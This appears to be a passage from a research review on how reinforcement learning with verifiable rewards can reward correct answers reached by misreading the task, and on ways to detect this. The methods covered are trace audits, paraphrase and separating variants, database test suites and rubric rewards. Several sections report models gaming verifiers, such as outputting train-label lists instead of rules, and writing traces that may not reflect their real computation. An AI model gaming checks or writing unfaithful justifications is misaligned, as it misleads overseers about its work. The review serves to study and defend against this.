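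### Whether the trace shows what the model did

Even a perfect audit of the text doesn't establish whether the model reached its answer the way the text describes. A trace is valid if its steps correctly derive the answer from the problem, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model could solve the right problem internally but write a justification based on a misreading, which may be what happened in the violin case. It could also misread the problem internally but write a valid trace, and an auditor would find nothing wrong.

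In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied validity in a setting where a program can check every step. They trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a set of artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in a manatee. The arithmetic uses only remainders after division by 23, so there are 23 possible answers. The generator specifies which quantities each step should use, and its checker tests whether every step uses them, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the trace ends with the requested quantity.

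In one problem, the number of organs in a manatee is its salivary glands plus its ilea (part of the gut). Each manatee has 21 salivary glands, and the marsh happens to have 21 manatees. A trace that added the number of manatees to the number of ilea would get the right total, but the checker would reject it for using the wrong quantity.

The main model learned only from valid traces, on problems with up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5 per cent of its correct answers had invalid traces. The team then tested it on longer problems. At 23 operations, the hardest level, it answered 58 per cent correctly, and 750 of its 2,376 correct answers (31.6 per cent) had invalid traces. A reader who checked only the form and the arithmetic would have missed slightly over half of these invalid traces, because their faults appeared only when compared with the problem.

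In 377 of the 750, the fault was a step that used the wrong quantities. The correct answer survived in several ways:

| What happened to the mistake | Cases |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity, or the result of the step, had the right value anyway | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value affected the answer, which still matched | 20 |
| The model never used the wrong value again | 4 |

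Counting these cases comes close to a mechanical count of misread successes, because in each one the model used a relation that differs from the one in the problem. They make up about 16 per cent of the correct answers at the hardest level. In some of them, the model may have read the problem correctly and slipped partway through the solution. With only 23 possible values and frequent multiplication by zero, a wrong solution is also much more likely to reach the right answer by chance than in ordinary maths.

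Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on swapped traces, pairing each problem with the working for an unrelated one. None of the traces these models wrote was valid, yet they answered 82 per cent of problems within the training range correctly. A model trained to give only the answer scored 87.6 per cent, as many problems in that range are short enough to solve without any working. At 15 operations, the swapped-trace models' accuracy fell to 20 per cent, against 98.8 per cent for the model trained on valid traces. Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent on these longer problems.

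A trace can also help a model without being readable. When the team scrambled the words in the first 30 per cent of the sentences in each training trace, none of the resulting model's traces passed the check, but it still scored 75 per cent at 15 operations, compared with 25 per cent for the model without traces.

Another of their tests suggests a source of false alarms. Every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When the team asked for an earlier one, the main model gave the correct answer but sometimes also calculated the later quantities. An auditor who reconstructed the question from such a trace could conclude that the model had answered the wrong question.

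These models have 124 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model, and Puduppully and colleagues measured validity, not faithfulness. The results show that a correct answer can come with an invalid trace even when every training example was valid, but not how often this happens in current models.

Results from larger models are more encouraging. In the text version of ConceptARC, the rules that models stated matched their own grids more than 90 per cent of the time. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested the influence of the trace directly, using four sizes of the Qwen3 model on questions about supplied documents. When the researchers replaced the correct answer in the trace with a wrong one, 40 to 64 per cent of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the documents were still there. The final answer clearly depended on the trace, but mainly on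 its conclusion, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the earlier steps had produced that conclusion.

The trace is therefore better evidence of a misreading when the model could not have answered without it. An auditor can check this by asking for the answer with no working. If the model does just as well, as the small models did on short problems, the trace may have been written to justify an answer the model reached in some other way. This is a particular risk for questions with two possible answers and a familiar result, like the violin question.

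### What an audit can establish, and at what cost

An audit can show that the written argument addresses a different problem from the one in the task. That is enough to reject the trace as a justification for the answer, even if the model had interpreted the task correctly. A designer who wants to reward only valid written solutions can withhold the reward on that evidence alone. The audit doesn't prove that the misreading caused the answer, and finding no misreading in the trace doesn't prove that the model read the task correctly.

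False alarms are the larger practical problem if misread successes are rare. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 correct answers come from misreading the task, and an auditor performs as well as Fable 5 did when it checked the physics solutions without seeing the reference answer. The auditor would find about 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 39 of the other 990, so only about one in six flagged answers would be a misread success. The real share could be lower, since Fable 5's detection rate was measured partly on solutions with wrong answers, and an auditor looking for any error would also flag harmless mistakes.

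In one Reasoning Jury test, a jury of four open models examined 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME. It flagged 372 of the 384 wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 correct ones, or about a third. Nobody checked those 505 by hand, so the flags could reflect real flaws, minor lapses in rigour or mistakes by the jury. Comparing the problem each solution solved with the one set would filter out most calculation slips and missing justifications. A reader would still have to tell misreadings from fair interpretations of an ambiguous task.

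At July 2026 prices, the jury of three gpt-oss-120b models cost about 6 cents per solution with a debate and 3 cents with consolidation, compared with 40 cents for a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6. But auditing a training run of a million rollouts would cost about $32,500 even with the cheapest option, and more with longer traces. Auditing only the rewarded rollouts costs less, and a random sample of them is enough to estimate how common misread successes are. Withholding reward from all misread successes requires auditing every rewarded rollout, and each false alarm then penalises a solution that deserved its reward.

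## Finding misreadings by rewording or changing the task

An audit of the trace covers only what the model wrote down. Another way to find misreadings is to change the task's wording or content and compare only the answers. A paraphrase test rewords the task without changing its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. A separating variant changes the task so that the intended reading and the misreading lead to different answers.

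In the earlier working-days task, the project starts on Saturday 1 March, and the answer is 10 whether or not the solver excludes the first day. A model that always overlooks the exclusion will therefore correctly answer 10 to every wording of the question. If the project starts on Monday 3 March instead, the correct answer is 9, but the model still answers 10.

A paraphrase test can detect misreadings that depend on the wording. It misses those the model makes under every wording, and it is generally poor at detecting misreadings that still produce the correct answer. For the Saturday project, a model that accounts for the exclusion under one wording but overlooks it under another gives the same answer both times. When a paraphrase does change the answer, at least one answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show which one, or whether the cause was a misreading or an arithmetic error.

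### How many variants a misreading survives

A single variant may have the same answer under both the correct reading and the misreading, so testers use several. If the answers match on a share s of the possible variants, a model that always misreads the task the same way and makes no other mistakes passes all n independent variants with probability sⁿ. If s is one half, the model passes all five of five variants with probability 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

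| Share of variants on which the readings agree | Chance of passing five | Variants needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 80% | 33% | 14 |
| 95% | 77% | 59 |

A condition that rarely matters therefore takes many random variants to test. The variants must also be independent. Five projects that all start on a weekend test the condition no better than one, because the exclusion makes no difference to any of them.

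A faithful solver that gets each variant right nine times in ten passes all five only 59 per cent of the time, so a single failure is poor evidence of a misreading. Passing all five still makes a misreading much less likely. If a misread attempt passes each variant with probability 0.45 and a faithful one with probability 0.9, the odds formula shows that passing all five divides the odds of a misreading by 32. If one solver in ten misreads the task, about one in 290 of those that pass all five will have misread it.

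### Programs that were right for the wrong reason

Researchers in semantic parsing, whose systems turn sentences into database queries or other small programs, worked on this problem years before RLVR. Writing correct programs by hand is slow, so they often trained the systems on questions and answers alone. The systems then learned "spurious programs", which give the right result but don't express what the sentence means.

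In *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017), one example instruction is for a man in a yellow hat to stand to the left of a woman in blue. A spurious program that moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1 produces the right result in that scene, but training on it would teach the system that "yellow hat" means "red shirt". On average, at least 1,600 programs produced the right result for each training example, and almost all of them had the wrong meaning.

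Reinforcement learning made this worse, because an untrained system is much more likely to produce a short program than a long one, and spurious programs are often short. If a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it receives about 99 per cent of the reinforcement. Guu and colleagues changed the update to spread reinforcement more evenly across all rewarded programs, which gives a rare correct program a better chance but doesn't identify which program is correct.

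Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, used separating variants to find out. One of their questions asks where an athlete's last first-place finish occurred, and the answer in the athlete's results table is Thailand. A program that picks the first-place finish with the longest time also returns Thailand, since that race was a relay. They made invented tables by reshuffling the cells in each column, and one of these separates the two programs:

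| Table | First-place finishes in order, with times | Last one | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Finland (46.69), Thailand (182.05) | Thailand | Thailand |
| Invented | Germany (180.32), China (47.12) | China | Germany |

Somebody has to supply the correct answer for each invented table, so Pasupat and Liang generated 30 tables per question and selected the five that would be most informative. They ran every candidate program on all 30 and grouped the programs that always gave the same answers. They then chose the five tables that minimised

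(1/N) Σ nᵢ log nᵢ,

where N is the number of groups and nᵢ is the number of groups that give the i-th pattern of answers. This measures how much uncertainty would remain, on average, after someone supplied the right answers. With eight groups and logarithms to base 2, a table on which only one group differs from the rest leaves 2.46 bits. A table that splits them four against four leaves 2 bits, and one that splits them into four pairs leaves 1. The calculation requires no knowledge of which program is correct or how the others go wrong.

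With perfect answers for the five tables, the method eliminated 98.3 per cent of the spurious programs. Crowd workers' less reliable answers eliminated every candidate program for 11.3 per cent of the questions, and the correct programs for 9 per cent. On the remaining questions, they eliminated 92.1 per cent of the spurious programs. These percentages are for candidates from an exhaustive search, about 25,000 per question, so they don't measure how often a trained system misreads a question.

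Later work used variants that a dataset already contained. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used a dataset that pairs each sentence with four images, since a spurious program will probably fail on at least one of them. A spurious program that agrees with the correct one on half of the images passes all four about 6 per cent of the time. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, compared different sentences and favoured programs that translate a shared phrase the same way each time. This helps only if the consistent translation is the right one.

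### Test suites for database queries

Text-to-SQL systems translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The usual verifier runs the system's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) replaced the single database with a set of databases chosen to expose wrong queries.

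They made small changes to the reference query, producing about 94 "neighbours" per question. If the reference asks for people aged 34 or over, one neighbour asks for people over 34 and another drops the age condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases and kept each one on which the reference gave a different result from a neighbour that no earlier database had distinguished from it. To distinguish all the age neighbours, the databases must include people younger than 34, exactly 34 and older than 34. On average they kept 42 databases per question.

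Across 21 systems on the Spider benchmark, checking on a single database overstated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average and by 11 points on the hardest questions.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) turns each generated query and its reference into logical constraints, then uses a solver to search for a small database on which their results differ. On BIRD, another common benchmark, this lowered the measured accuracy of ten systems by 11.3 to 14.2 points.

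A system that disagreed with the reference on a separating database was not always wrong. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. All ten systems disagreed with the reference, which turned out to contain a faulty condition. Another question asked how many male patients with Behçet's disease had been tested in certain years. The system's query counted patients and the reference counted examinations, and Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both defensible. A separating database shows that two readings differ, but someone still has to decide which one the question specifies.

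Training rewards have the same weakness as benchmarks. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar tool to check the rewarded queries of a model in training. For 32.8 per cent of them, the tool found a database on which the query and the reference gave different results, and this share did not fall during training. One rewarded query averaged the prices of items, while the reference averaged the totals of orders. Their results matched because each of the customer's orders contained a single item.

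That query may reflect a misreading or just poor SQL. Ignoring a definition in the prompt is a clearer misreading. One BIRD prompt defined "sodium-free" as containing no sodium, but the model counted every recipe with a sodium value below 5. Zhu and colleagues found that models ignored definitions in this way in 8 of 33 failures. The sodium answer was wrong, but it would have earned full reward on a database with no sodium values between 0 and 5. *Reward Blindness* (2026) reports that 0.9 to 8.9 per cent of queries violated supplied definitions, and lists these violations among the errors that a reward based only on results cannot detect when the output stays the same.

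### Hidden databases in the reward

Developers can also compute the reward on task variants where a misreading gives a different answer. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, ran each of the model's queries on the original database and on two or three altered copies that the model never saw. In one example, the model was asked how many distinct customers had bought a grocery product, but its query counted orders. Every buyer in the original database had placed one order, so both counts were 10. In an altered copy, the correct answer was 12 and the model's query returned 15.

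They tested this reward on 1,814 realistic wrong queries, which they made by planting bugs in correct ones. With the original database alone, 29.5 per cent of them earned full reward. Adding the copies reduced this to 16.8 per cent, and none of 2,847 correct queries lost its reward.

Training with the copies did not clearly produce a better model. Rai and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model three times with each reward, using a milder version of the copy-based reward that gave partial credit for matching some of the copies. On new questions about similar databases, the model trained with copies was right on 8.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 11.7 per cent for the model trained without them. On Spider, the model trained with copies did 1.6 points better. The better-performing reward also varied between training runs. The two rewards disagreed on only 5 to 7 per cent of rollouts,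 so there was little for the copies to correct. Zhang's comparison of weak and strong code tests had a similar result.

### Four meanings of "not"

In database work, researchers usually discover a misreading after the fact. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, built a benchmark in which they control the competing readings from the start. NAF-Bench gives a model a set of rules that contain the word "not", specifies one of four formal meanings for it, and asks whether a statement is true. One of their examples has four rules:

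- a is true if b is true.
- b is true if c is not true.
- c is true if d is not true.
- d is true if b is not true.

The question is whether a is true. Suppose b is true. Only the second rule can make it true, so c must not be true. That requires d to be true, which in turn requires b not to be true, a contradiction. Now suppose b is not true. Then d is true, so c is not, so b is true, which is another contradiction. The rules therefore have no stable model, which is roughly a consistent way to decide which statements are true. Each meaning of "not" handles this differently:

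| Specified meaning | What it asks | Answer for a |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Is a true in at least one stable model? | No, because there are none |
| Skeptical | Is a true in every stable model? | Yes, because no stable model is an exception |
| Well-founded | Do the rules settle whether a is true? | Undefined |
| SLDNF | Does a step-by-step search for a proof succeed or fail? | The search goes round the loop forever |

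The main test uses 120 larger sets of rules. Thirty are control items, which have no such loop, so all four meanings give "yes". A model can therefore get a control item right while using the wrong meaning, which is a misread success by design. The other 90 are divergent items, on which the meanings don't all agree, so they serve as the separating variants.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly. The older o4-mini was nearly perfect except under the well-founded meaning, where it scored 81 per cent, mostly because it recognised that a loop was undefined and then treated "undefined" as "false". Open models did much worse:

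| Model | Accuracy across the four meanings | Control items | Divergent items, by type of loop | Answer changed when rules were reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59–74% | 65% | 62–72% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 31–72% | 81% | 35–52% | 67% |
| Llama3-8B | 31–67% | 78% | 30–51% | 64% |

A benchmark of only control items would have ranked Qwen last of the three open models, although it was the best of them on the divergent items. The last column shows the results of a paraphrase test, in which Bao and colleagues presented each set of rules in four orders and counted how often the answer changed at least once. Changing the story around the rules, for example from sensor alarms to audits, also changed the open models' answers in 23 to 41 per cent of cases.

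A model could have given steady answers without using the specified meaning. When the prompt specified no meaning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers to all 120 items. They said "yes" when at least one stable model existed and the statement was true in all of them, and otherwise said that the answer could not be determined. This default matches none of the four meanings, but it gives the well-founded answer on 90 of the 120 items. A model that kept to it when asked for the well-founded meaning would answer five randomly chosen items all correctly about 24 per cent of the time, and a paraphrase test would not reveal the misreading.

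The main test can't distinguish every pair of meanings either. On all 90 divergent items, "cannot be determined" is the correct option under both the well-founded and the SLDNF meanings, so a model that confused the two could still score 100 per cent. The public version of the benchmark includes a type of loop for which the two meanings give different answers.

### Correct answers that the trace did not earn

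Thirty of the divergent items contain a loop like the one in the four-rule example. Under the skeptical meaning, the correct answer is "yes", but only because no stable model exists. A language model that misses the contradiction and follows the rules forward will also output "yes". Bao and colleagues therefore counted an answer as "earned" only if the trace contained a statement that there was no stable model. They also asked about the same 30 sets of rules under the credulous meaning, which makes the correct answer "no".

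| Model | Correct under the skeptical meaning | Of these, earned | Correct under the credulous meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Llama3-8B | 25 | 0 | 2 |

A program identified the earned answers by searching for particular phrases, so it may have missed some that used other words. The credulous results don't depend on the traces, and they also suggest that most of Qwen's and Llama's correct skeptical answers came from overlooking the loop.

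A model that overlooks the loop may understand what "skeptical" means but fail to notice that the rules contradict each other, so the error is not necessarily a misreading of the task. In another experiment, the open models only translated the rules into a formal program, and a solver applied the well-founded meaning. Accuracy rose from 49–62 per cent to 74–95 per cent. The models could therefore read most of the rules correctly, and mainly struggled to apply the specified meaning of "not".

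### Lists in place of rules

The label-listing result in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from a benchmark in which the model reads descriptions of trains and their cars and must find a rule that explains which trains go east. In a small example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. One valid rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the output gives each train the right direction, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

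*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) exposed such lists by renaming the trains and cars and running the model's original output on the renamed task. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses names that no longer exist. Renaming keeps the meaning of the task, as a paraphrase does, but it can distinguish a rule from a list because the model doesn't answer again.

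GPT-5 nano produced 368 such lists in 1,000 tasks. On the 250 hardest tasks, it produced 184 lists and found a valid rule only about 3 per cent of the time, so lists made up roughly 96 per cent of the outputs that passed the original check. GPT-5 produced only four lists in the 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Some lists looked like rules, for example that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars.

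Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models trained without RLVR produced a list, but neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with it. The team could also only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the original check, from around step 250 the reward exceeded what the model would have earned on the renamed tasks, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero when the renamed check set the reward.

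These lists probably result from gaming rather than misreading. Renaming detects outputs that depend on names, whatever the reason, but it misses a misreading based on a real property of the trains. In the small example, the rule "a train goes east if it has no blue car" passes both checks. Adding a train whose only car is green would distinguish that rule from the one about red cars.

### When a new wording changes the task

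Both kinds of test depend on the tester knowing how the change affects the answer. A small slip in a paraphrase can change the meaning without the tester noticing. "Excluding the first day" and "leaving out the first working day" give the same count for a project that starts on a Monday, but for the project that starts on Saturday 1 March, they give 10 and 9. A tester who compared the wordings only on the Monday project would think they were equivalent, and might later mark a model wrong for reading the Saturday version correctly.

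NAF-Bench reduces this risk by generating the wording from formal rules whose answers solvers have checked. But some of its templates say "if and only if" where the formal rule says only "if". In everyday logic, the one-way version of the loop among b, c and d is consistent, since all three can be true, while the two-way version is a contradiction. This difference doesn't matter to a model that applies the specified meanings of "not", but a model that falls back on everyday logic has been given two different problems and may be right to answer them differently. Reordering the rules can also matter, because the SLDNF search can depend on their order, though Bao and colleagues checked that it made no difference for the items they used.

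A separating variant can go wrong by breaking an assumption the solver was entitled to make. Zhong and colleagues describe a basketball database with one column for the scores and another for whether team A won. Comparing the scores is a reasonable way to find the games that A won, but a randomly generated database may record a win for the team with fewer points. A query that compares scores then fails even though it is based on a correct reading of the question. In Pasupat and Liang's study, some of the invented tables listed people who died before they were born, which contributed to the crowd workers' errors. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by making every altered copy obey the same business rules as the original.

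### Choosing variants without knowing the misreading

A tester who already suspects a particular misreading can build a variant against it. Otherwise, the most systematic approach is to assume that the model might have misread any part of the specification. For the working-days task, the tester would drop the exclusion, count calendar days instead of working days, and exclude the last day as well, then look for dates on which each change alters the answer. Zhong and colleagues use their neighbours this way. The approach works best for conditions that the model dropped or altered, because a condition that the model invented may not resemble any of the neighbours.

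If several candidate solutions are available, their disagreements can guide the choice of how to change the task, as in Pasupat and Liang's method. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) avoids the need for correct answers by running the candidate programs on many inputs and discarding the programs that behave differently from the majority. This fails when most candidates share the misreading. In the physics question about symmetry factors, all four attempts added the reciprocals, so a majority vote would have kept the error.

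When Rai and colleagues selected their altered databases with knowledge of the planted bugs, only 1.5 per cent of the wrong queries still earned full reward, compared with 16.8 per cent when they selected the databases without it. Most of the wrong queries that survived had bugs that the chosen copies happened not to affect. A larger database also helped. With 50 customers, 29.2 per cent of the wrong queries passed, but with 500 only 0.8 per cent did, because a larger database is more likely to contain the unusual cases where two readings give different results.

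These methods are easiest to use when the output is a program, since the tester can run the same program on any number of inputs. If the output is a single number, the tester has to ask the model again for each variant, such as a request for a different quantity from the same problem. The model may read the new version differently, especially if the change draws attention to the condition it had overlooked. The tester can then estimate how often the model misreads that kind of task, but can't establish whether a particular rewarded answer came from a misreading.

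## Finer answers, stronger tests and graded reasoning

Separating variants require a second version of each task and someone to supply its answer. A designer can also keep the task unchanged and make the reward harder to earn by asking for a finer-grained answer, adding tests or grading the reasoning.

| Requirement | Misreadings it catches | Misreadings it lets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
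| A number instead of yes or no | Those that change the number | Those that lead to the same number | Checkers reject correct answers over form or rounding |
| Intermediate quantities | Those that change any requested quantity | Those that affect only steps nobody asked about | The request may give away the right reading |
| The rule as well as the output | Wrong rules that happen to give the right output | Cases where the solver states one rule and uses another | Someone has to judge the rule |
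| A test for each clause | Dropped or altered conditions in a program | Those that the test-writer shares | Tests may reject valid programs over details the task left open |
| A rubric for the problem | Those that the rubric covers or the grader notices | Those that the grader shares or treats as minor | A model has to grade every attempt |

### What a finer answer exposes

Two different solutions can give the same numerical answer. AIME answers are whole numbers, so when the solution is a fraction m/n, the competition often asks for m + n. Mang and colleagues describe a solver whose faulty logic gives a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22. Both fractions give 29, so asking for the fraction itself would have exposed the error.

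Asking for intermediate quantities helps when two readings lead to the same final answer. In another example from Mang and colleagues, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model treated each of the three moves as a full round, so it went back only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was correct because two rounds return any point to where it began. If the task had also asked for the position after five rounds, the model would have given (7, −1) instead of (7, 3). They call this a logical error, but the model may also have misread what counts as a round.

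The requested answer has to depend on the condition the model might misread. For the project that starts on Saturday 1 March, a list of the counted dates doesn't distinguish the two readings, because both count the same ten weekdays. Asking which day the model excluded can distinguish them, but it also reminds the model to exclude one. The model may answer that question correctly and still overlook the exclusion when nobody asks about it.

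In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, asking for the eigenvalues to two decimal places instead of a count would have exposed the model that took two different eigenvalues to be identical. The violin question is harder to fix. It could ask why the frequency falls, but someone would then have to grade the explanation, just as Beger and colleagues had to classify the rules that models stated for ConceptARC.

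*PhysMent* (2026), a physics benchmark, shows how much counting sub-answers can change a score. GLM-5 had a pass rate of 45.2 per cent but scored only 35.1 per cent when each sub-answer counted, because it often reached the right final value but missed the values before it. GPT-5.5 rose from 50.0 to 58.3 per cent because it gained partial credit. Neither change measures misreading, since an arithmetic slip can cause a missed sub-answer as easily as a misreading can.

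*LongTraceRL* (2026) uses intermediate answers in training. Its questions depend on a chain of facts in long documents, and the model earns extra reward for naming the entities along the chain. The extra reward applies only when the final answer is correct, since otherwise the model could earn it by listing every name it found.

Finer answers are harder to mark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* attributes most grader errors to rule-based checkers that fail to recognise an equivalent formula or a different convention. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), language model graders also gave too little credit to correct answers in 9 cases, and in 12 when they had the reference solution. Yeadon and colleagues' annotators did not automatically accept 0.18 for a reference value of 0.175, because the rounding could hide a real difference.

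This tradeoff is often still worthwhile. Suppose that replacing a yes/no question with a formula cuts a misread attempt's chance of reward from 0.5 to 0.05, while formatting disputes cut a faithful attempt's chance from 0.9 to 0.7. The ratio of the two chances, a/c, falls from 0.56 to 0.07, so the odds that a rewarded answer is misread also fall by a factor of nearly eight. However, more than a fifth of the faithful attempts that would have been rewarded no longer are.

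### A test for each clause

For code, the equivalent of a finer answer is a set of tests in which every clause of the specification changes the result of at least one test. HumanEval+ adds many automatically generated tests to HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Correct Is Not Enough* that their best version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 72.6 per cent of the tasks under the original tests and 64.0 per cent under HumanEval+, which implies that about 12 per cent of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. The extra tests try unusual inputs instead of going through the specification clause by clause, so they catch ordinary bugs along with misreadings.

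Writing tests for each clause, as Yao and colleagues did in their audit, targets misreadings more directly. But tests derived from a reference solution encode the same interpretation of the task, and in its audits of SWE-bench, OpenAI found many tests that required details missing from the issue. Stronger tests also may not produce a better model, as Zhang found with MBPP.

### From scoring answers to scoring steps

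*Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. The trained model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a grader model helped choose one. One version of the grader was trained to predict whether the final answer was correct, and the other was trained on people's labels for individual steps.

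| What the model learned from | Grader | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with correct answers | Trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Its own solutions that the grader rated highest | Trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Solutions written by people | Trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Solutions written by people | Trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

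The two approaches gave similar accuracy, but training directly on final answers produced about three times as much flawed reasoning behind correct answers. The reasoning figures are rough, and the 12.4 per cent could be anywhere from 2.1 to 22.8 per cent, depending on whether both human raters or only one had to find an error.

The grader trained only on answers judged steps fairly well. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85 per cent of the time and its own training labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. Such a grader should learn to mark down misreadings that usually lead to wrong answers, but not those that usually lead to right ones, because its training labels count solutions with right answers as correct. The study counted all reasoning errors together, so it doesn't give a rate for misreadings.

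### The "Miracle Steps" study

A rubric lists what a sound solution to a particular problem must contain, which allows partial credit. Before building such a reward, Mang and colleagues worked out the six types of unsound success mentioned earlier. Four annotators examined an outcome-trained Qwen model's solutions to 170 problems from AIME 2024 and three other maths benchmarks, with four solutions per problem, and counted the cases of each type:

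| Kind | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Getting 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the task asks for m + n |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n |
| Miracle Steps | 21 | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working |
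| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the task asks for \|x\| |

In the test described earlier, when the model had to answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. For an AIME problem, 64 different random guesses would include the correct answer only 6.4 per cent of the time, so the model had some information about the answers. It may have remembered them or narrowed them down from cues in the question. For a problem with the answer 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, but also 675 and 1350.

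They then gave four leading models of 2025 one attempt at each of 32 selected questions. People judged the reasoning behind the correct answers:

| Model | Correct answers | Of these, flawed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These percentages are not general rates, because the team chose only questions that the small Qwen model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound solution. These questions therefore have a shortcut to the right answer, and a sound solution is hard to find. The o4-mini figure may also be too high, since that model often left out steps and the annotators could not always tell whether its method was valid.

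At least one of the flaws depends on how one reads the question. The question places the points D, E, C and F on a line, and the annotators faulted all the models for ignoring other orders of the points. But a reader could reasonably assume the points lie in the order listed, in which case the models had no other orders to consider.

### What the rubric reward changed

For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric and used it to score sample solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce these scores, and its score replaced the right-or-wrong reward. Writing a rubric takes one call to Gemini per problem, whereas having Gemini grade about ten solutions step by step would take around 200.

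Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has the correct final answer. Verified Pass@N also requires that attempt's reasoning to be sound, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2024, the rubric reward raised verified Pass@1024 from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent, or from about 8 to about 19 of the 30 problems. One sound solution in 1,024 attempts is enough to count, so these figures do not measure how often the model's reasoning is sound. The share of problems with correct answers but no solution judged sound fell from 31.2 to 21.3 per cent.

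Miracle Steps fell by 71 per cent, from 175 cases to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer. For example, the rubric-trained model found a sound solution to the moving-point problem and then made a mistake while checking it.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so the human checks matter. In one sample, people accepted 555 solutions and considered 304 flawed. Gemini flagged 93 of the accepted solutions and missed only 9 of the flawed ones, so about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. However, it did not favour the rubric-trained model.

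The improvement looks smaller in the same human labels than in the headline figures. People found flaws in about 38 per cent of the outcome-trained model's correct answers and 33 per cent of the rubric-trained model's. The rubric-trained model answered more questions correctly, and the extra questions may have been harder, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the reward seems to have changed the kind of flaw more than the share of correct answers with flaws.

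The study did not count misreadings. In the sample rubric that guided Gemini, identifying the goal and choosing a strategy earn one point out of ten. A solver who misreads the goal could lose just that point if the grader marks the later steps against the misread goal, or nearly all ten if the grader marks them against the real one.

### Rewarding a plan that another model can use

Han and colleagues reward reasoning for being useful to a second model. A planner writes the reasoning, and a frozen executor receives the task and the reasoning and produces the answer or program. The planner's reward is

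0.5V + 0.5qu,

where V is 1 if the result passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and u is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it. Compared with training on V alone, this raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 points on maths, across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The share of passing HumanEval programs that failed the stricter tests stayed at about 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B under either reward.

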